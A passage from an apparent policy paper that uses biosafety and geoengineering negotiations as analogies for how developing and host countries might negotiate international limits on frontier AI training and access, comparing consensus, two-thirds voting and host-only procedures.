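Like gene drives, solar geoengineering would affect countries that never agreed to it, and governments gain no export advantage by opposing it. The clearest difference is that African governments saw gene drives as a possible way to control malaria, while the environment ministers saw no comparable benefit in solar geoengineering. African critics have called it a distraction from cutting emissions. Hot countries may have much to gain from a cooler planet, but the ministers evidently did not expect to benefit on acceptable terms.

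African governments returned to strong precaution on solar geoengineering, where they saw a shared danger and little benefit for themselves. This counts against the idea that developing countries have simply become less cautious since the 1990s. It also supports the separate predictions for AI, since a training limit could look to these governments like a halt on someone else's experiment, while an access limit would take away something they want. The support is modest because no African country relies on solar geoengineering, whereas Africans already use AI every day, so even a training limit could seem to threaten an existing benefit.

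Mulugetta et al. (2023), who oppose the technology, describe how African leaders and other developing countries helped to defeat a proposal at the Environment Assembly for more research into its benefits and risks. These countries stopped the UN from endorsing research, but they could not stop laboratories elsewhere from doing it. Vanuatu tried another route in March 2024, when it argued before the International Court of Justice that existing law already forbids developing or using the technology. A small state worried about frontier AI could try a similar argument without waiting for a treaty.

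### One draft under three procedures

Suppose 136 governments meet to discuss a draft with two articles. Article 1 requires a developer to stop training a model once tests show that it can break into well-defended networks without human help. Training may resume when outside inspectors accept the safeguards. Article 2 forbids anyone to offer or use such a model until then. Six of the governments host frontier developers and 130 do not, which roughly matches the balance at Cartagena in 1999. Six is a high estimate, because the leading developers are mostly in the United States and China.

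If the meeting works by consensus, any one of the six can block the draft. The Montreal negotiators won over the exporters partly by applying a lighter procedure to grain. The equivalent here would be to replace the duty to stop training with a duty to inform other governments. Negotiators would probably add the phrase "case by case" to Article 2, since African governments could hold up the article as they did the gene drive text.

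Concessions of that kind brought only one of the six exporters, Uruguay, into the Cartagena Protocol. At the same rate, one of the six hosts would ratify the AI treaty. If that host were neither the United States nor China, the treaty would not cover most frontier AI development.

Suppose the meeting can adopt each article by a two-thirds vote, and a government that disagrees can opt out. A two-thirds majority of 136 is 91 votes, so Article 1 would pass even if 39 of the 130 joined the six hosts in voting against it. Article 2 would fail if 40 of the 130 joined the hosts in voting against it. The African Group has 54 members, so if all attended and voted together, they could defeat the access limit on their own. The likely result is a strict rule on training and a weak one on access.

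The six hosts would then opt out of Article 1, and the rule would not bind anyone who trains frontier models. *Advancing a Global Framework* proposes regular public assessments of countries' participation, with consequences for their reputations, to discourage arbitrary withdrawals. That might influence a government that values its standing at the UN, but probably not the present American one. The 130 would have more influence as buyers. They could refuse to buy services from any company that ignored Article 1, but they would lose the access that many of them came to secure.

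In the third version, only the six hosts negotiate. They can inspect the developers, and a company has few places to go if all six enforce the same rule. But a small group does not guarantee a strict agreement. The 46 members of the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, negotiated the first binding treaty on AI with 11 observer states. Ten states had signed it by December 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *The first international treaty on AI governance*). Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the treaty to have limited effect because it exempts most private-sector activity, and private companies build the frontier models.

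The six hosts would each worry about falling behind the others, so they would probably set a high trigger for the training limit in Article 1. They would have less reason to soften the access limit in Article 2, since none of them would mind keeping a dangerous hacking tool from foreigners. If developing countries took no part in the negotiations, the training limit could therefore be looser and the access limit stricter, the reverse of what most developing countries would probably choose.

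| Procedure | Strictness | Coverage | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of 136 | Low on training, low on access | About 1 host in 6 | Small, mostly through national laws that cite the treaty |
| Two-thirds vote with opt-outs | High on training, low on access | Possibly no hosts | Small, unless buyers refuse the products |
| Six hosts only | Low to medium on training, high on access | 6 hosts in 6 | Potentially the largest, but lost if one big host leaves |

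These scores are rough, and the counts depend on how well the analogy with 1999 holds. They still show that the procedures differ most on coverage. More developing-country votes would make a training limit stricter under two-thirds voting but would hardly matter under consensus, where the hosts can block the limit anyway.

The three procedures could be combined. Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention on AI, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves details to later protocols, but with firm obligations from the start wherever states already agree. For example, the six hosts could write a protocol on training while all 136 governments negotiated one on access and incident reports. The CBD took much the same two-step approach, and its parties needed almost eight years to reach the Cartagena Protocol.

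### Objections to the analogy

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) instead draws its lessons for AI from international security agreements, because it treats advanced AI as a global security risk. A modified crop usually spreads slowly from where someone planted it, but an AI system could attack computers in many countries within days. Under the Cartagena Protocol, an importing country may take 270 days to decide whether to accept a modified seed. Such a procedure would be useless against an attack of that speed, so biosafety is a poor guide to how an AI threshold should work.

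The pattern may still be a fair guide to what governments will ask for, because they can be slow to change their demands even when the danger grows quickly. The security breaches of 2026 worried leaders in Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to The Straits Times, but at the UN in September they mostly asked for a fairer share of influence over the rules. Bąk and colleagues write that policymakers in their part of Asia have "barely moved the needle" on catastrophic risk because they are busy trying to keep pace with foreign technology. An attack that shut down hospitals in Nairobi or Dhaka might change this quickly. Kenya's cabinet banned genetically modified food within two months of a single alarming but unsound study.

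Another objection is that negotiators designed biosafety rules for seeds and grain, while AI models are services and files. The CBD has already struggled with a similar problem, because companies that work from a genetic sequence on a computer no longer need the physical sample. Tsioumani and Rabitz describe how this threatened to bypass national rules on sharing the benefits, and the parties responded by agreeing on a voluntary fund in Cali. A country that tried to control downloaded models through customs would have the same difficulty.

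A hosted AI model is safer than an organism released with a gene drive because the provider can withdraw the model at any time, but this also makes users dependent on the company. Developing countries objected to sterile seed partly because farmers would have to return to the seller every year. Some may object for a similar reason to an access limit that allowed only hosted services and banned models that people can download and run. They would then be opposing a safety rule to protect their independence, and biosafety negotiators rarely had to choose between the two.

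A third difficulty is that developing countries may accept a weaker or stronger threshold in exchange for something they want more. The CBD has often worked through package deals, which included its 2010 protocol on benefit-sharing and its 2022 agreement to share benefits from sequence data. Tsioumani and Rabitz point out that no biosafety decision was considered important enough to enter the 2022 package. In 2024 the parties put training and technology transfer ahead of assessing the risks of synthetic biology. An offer of computing power, cheap access to AI and a seat on the relevant committee might similarly persuade many governments to drop demands for strict limits on developers.

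The same offer could also lead to stricter limits, if governments that host developers promised poorer countries safe versions of advanced models in return for accepting controls on the dangerous ones. Abungu and colleagues argue for bringing these countries into the talks early, since a government that has to fight for a voice is likely to distrust the result. A government that had a say and reliable access to useful models would have less reason to see a threshold as a way of holding it back. But companies or their home governments would have to keep the promise of access, and some of the delegates who left Montreal in 2000 already doubted such promises.
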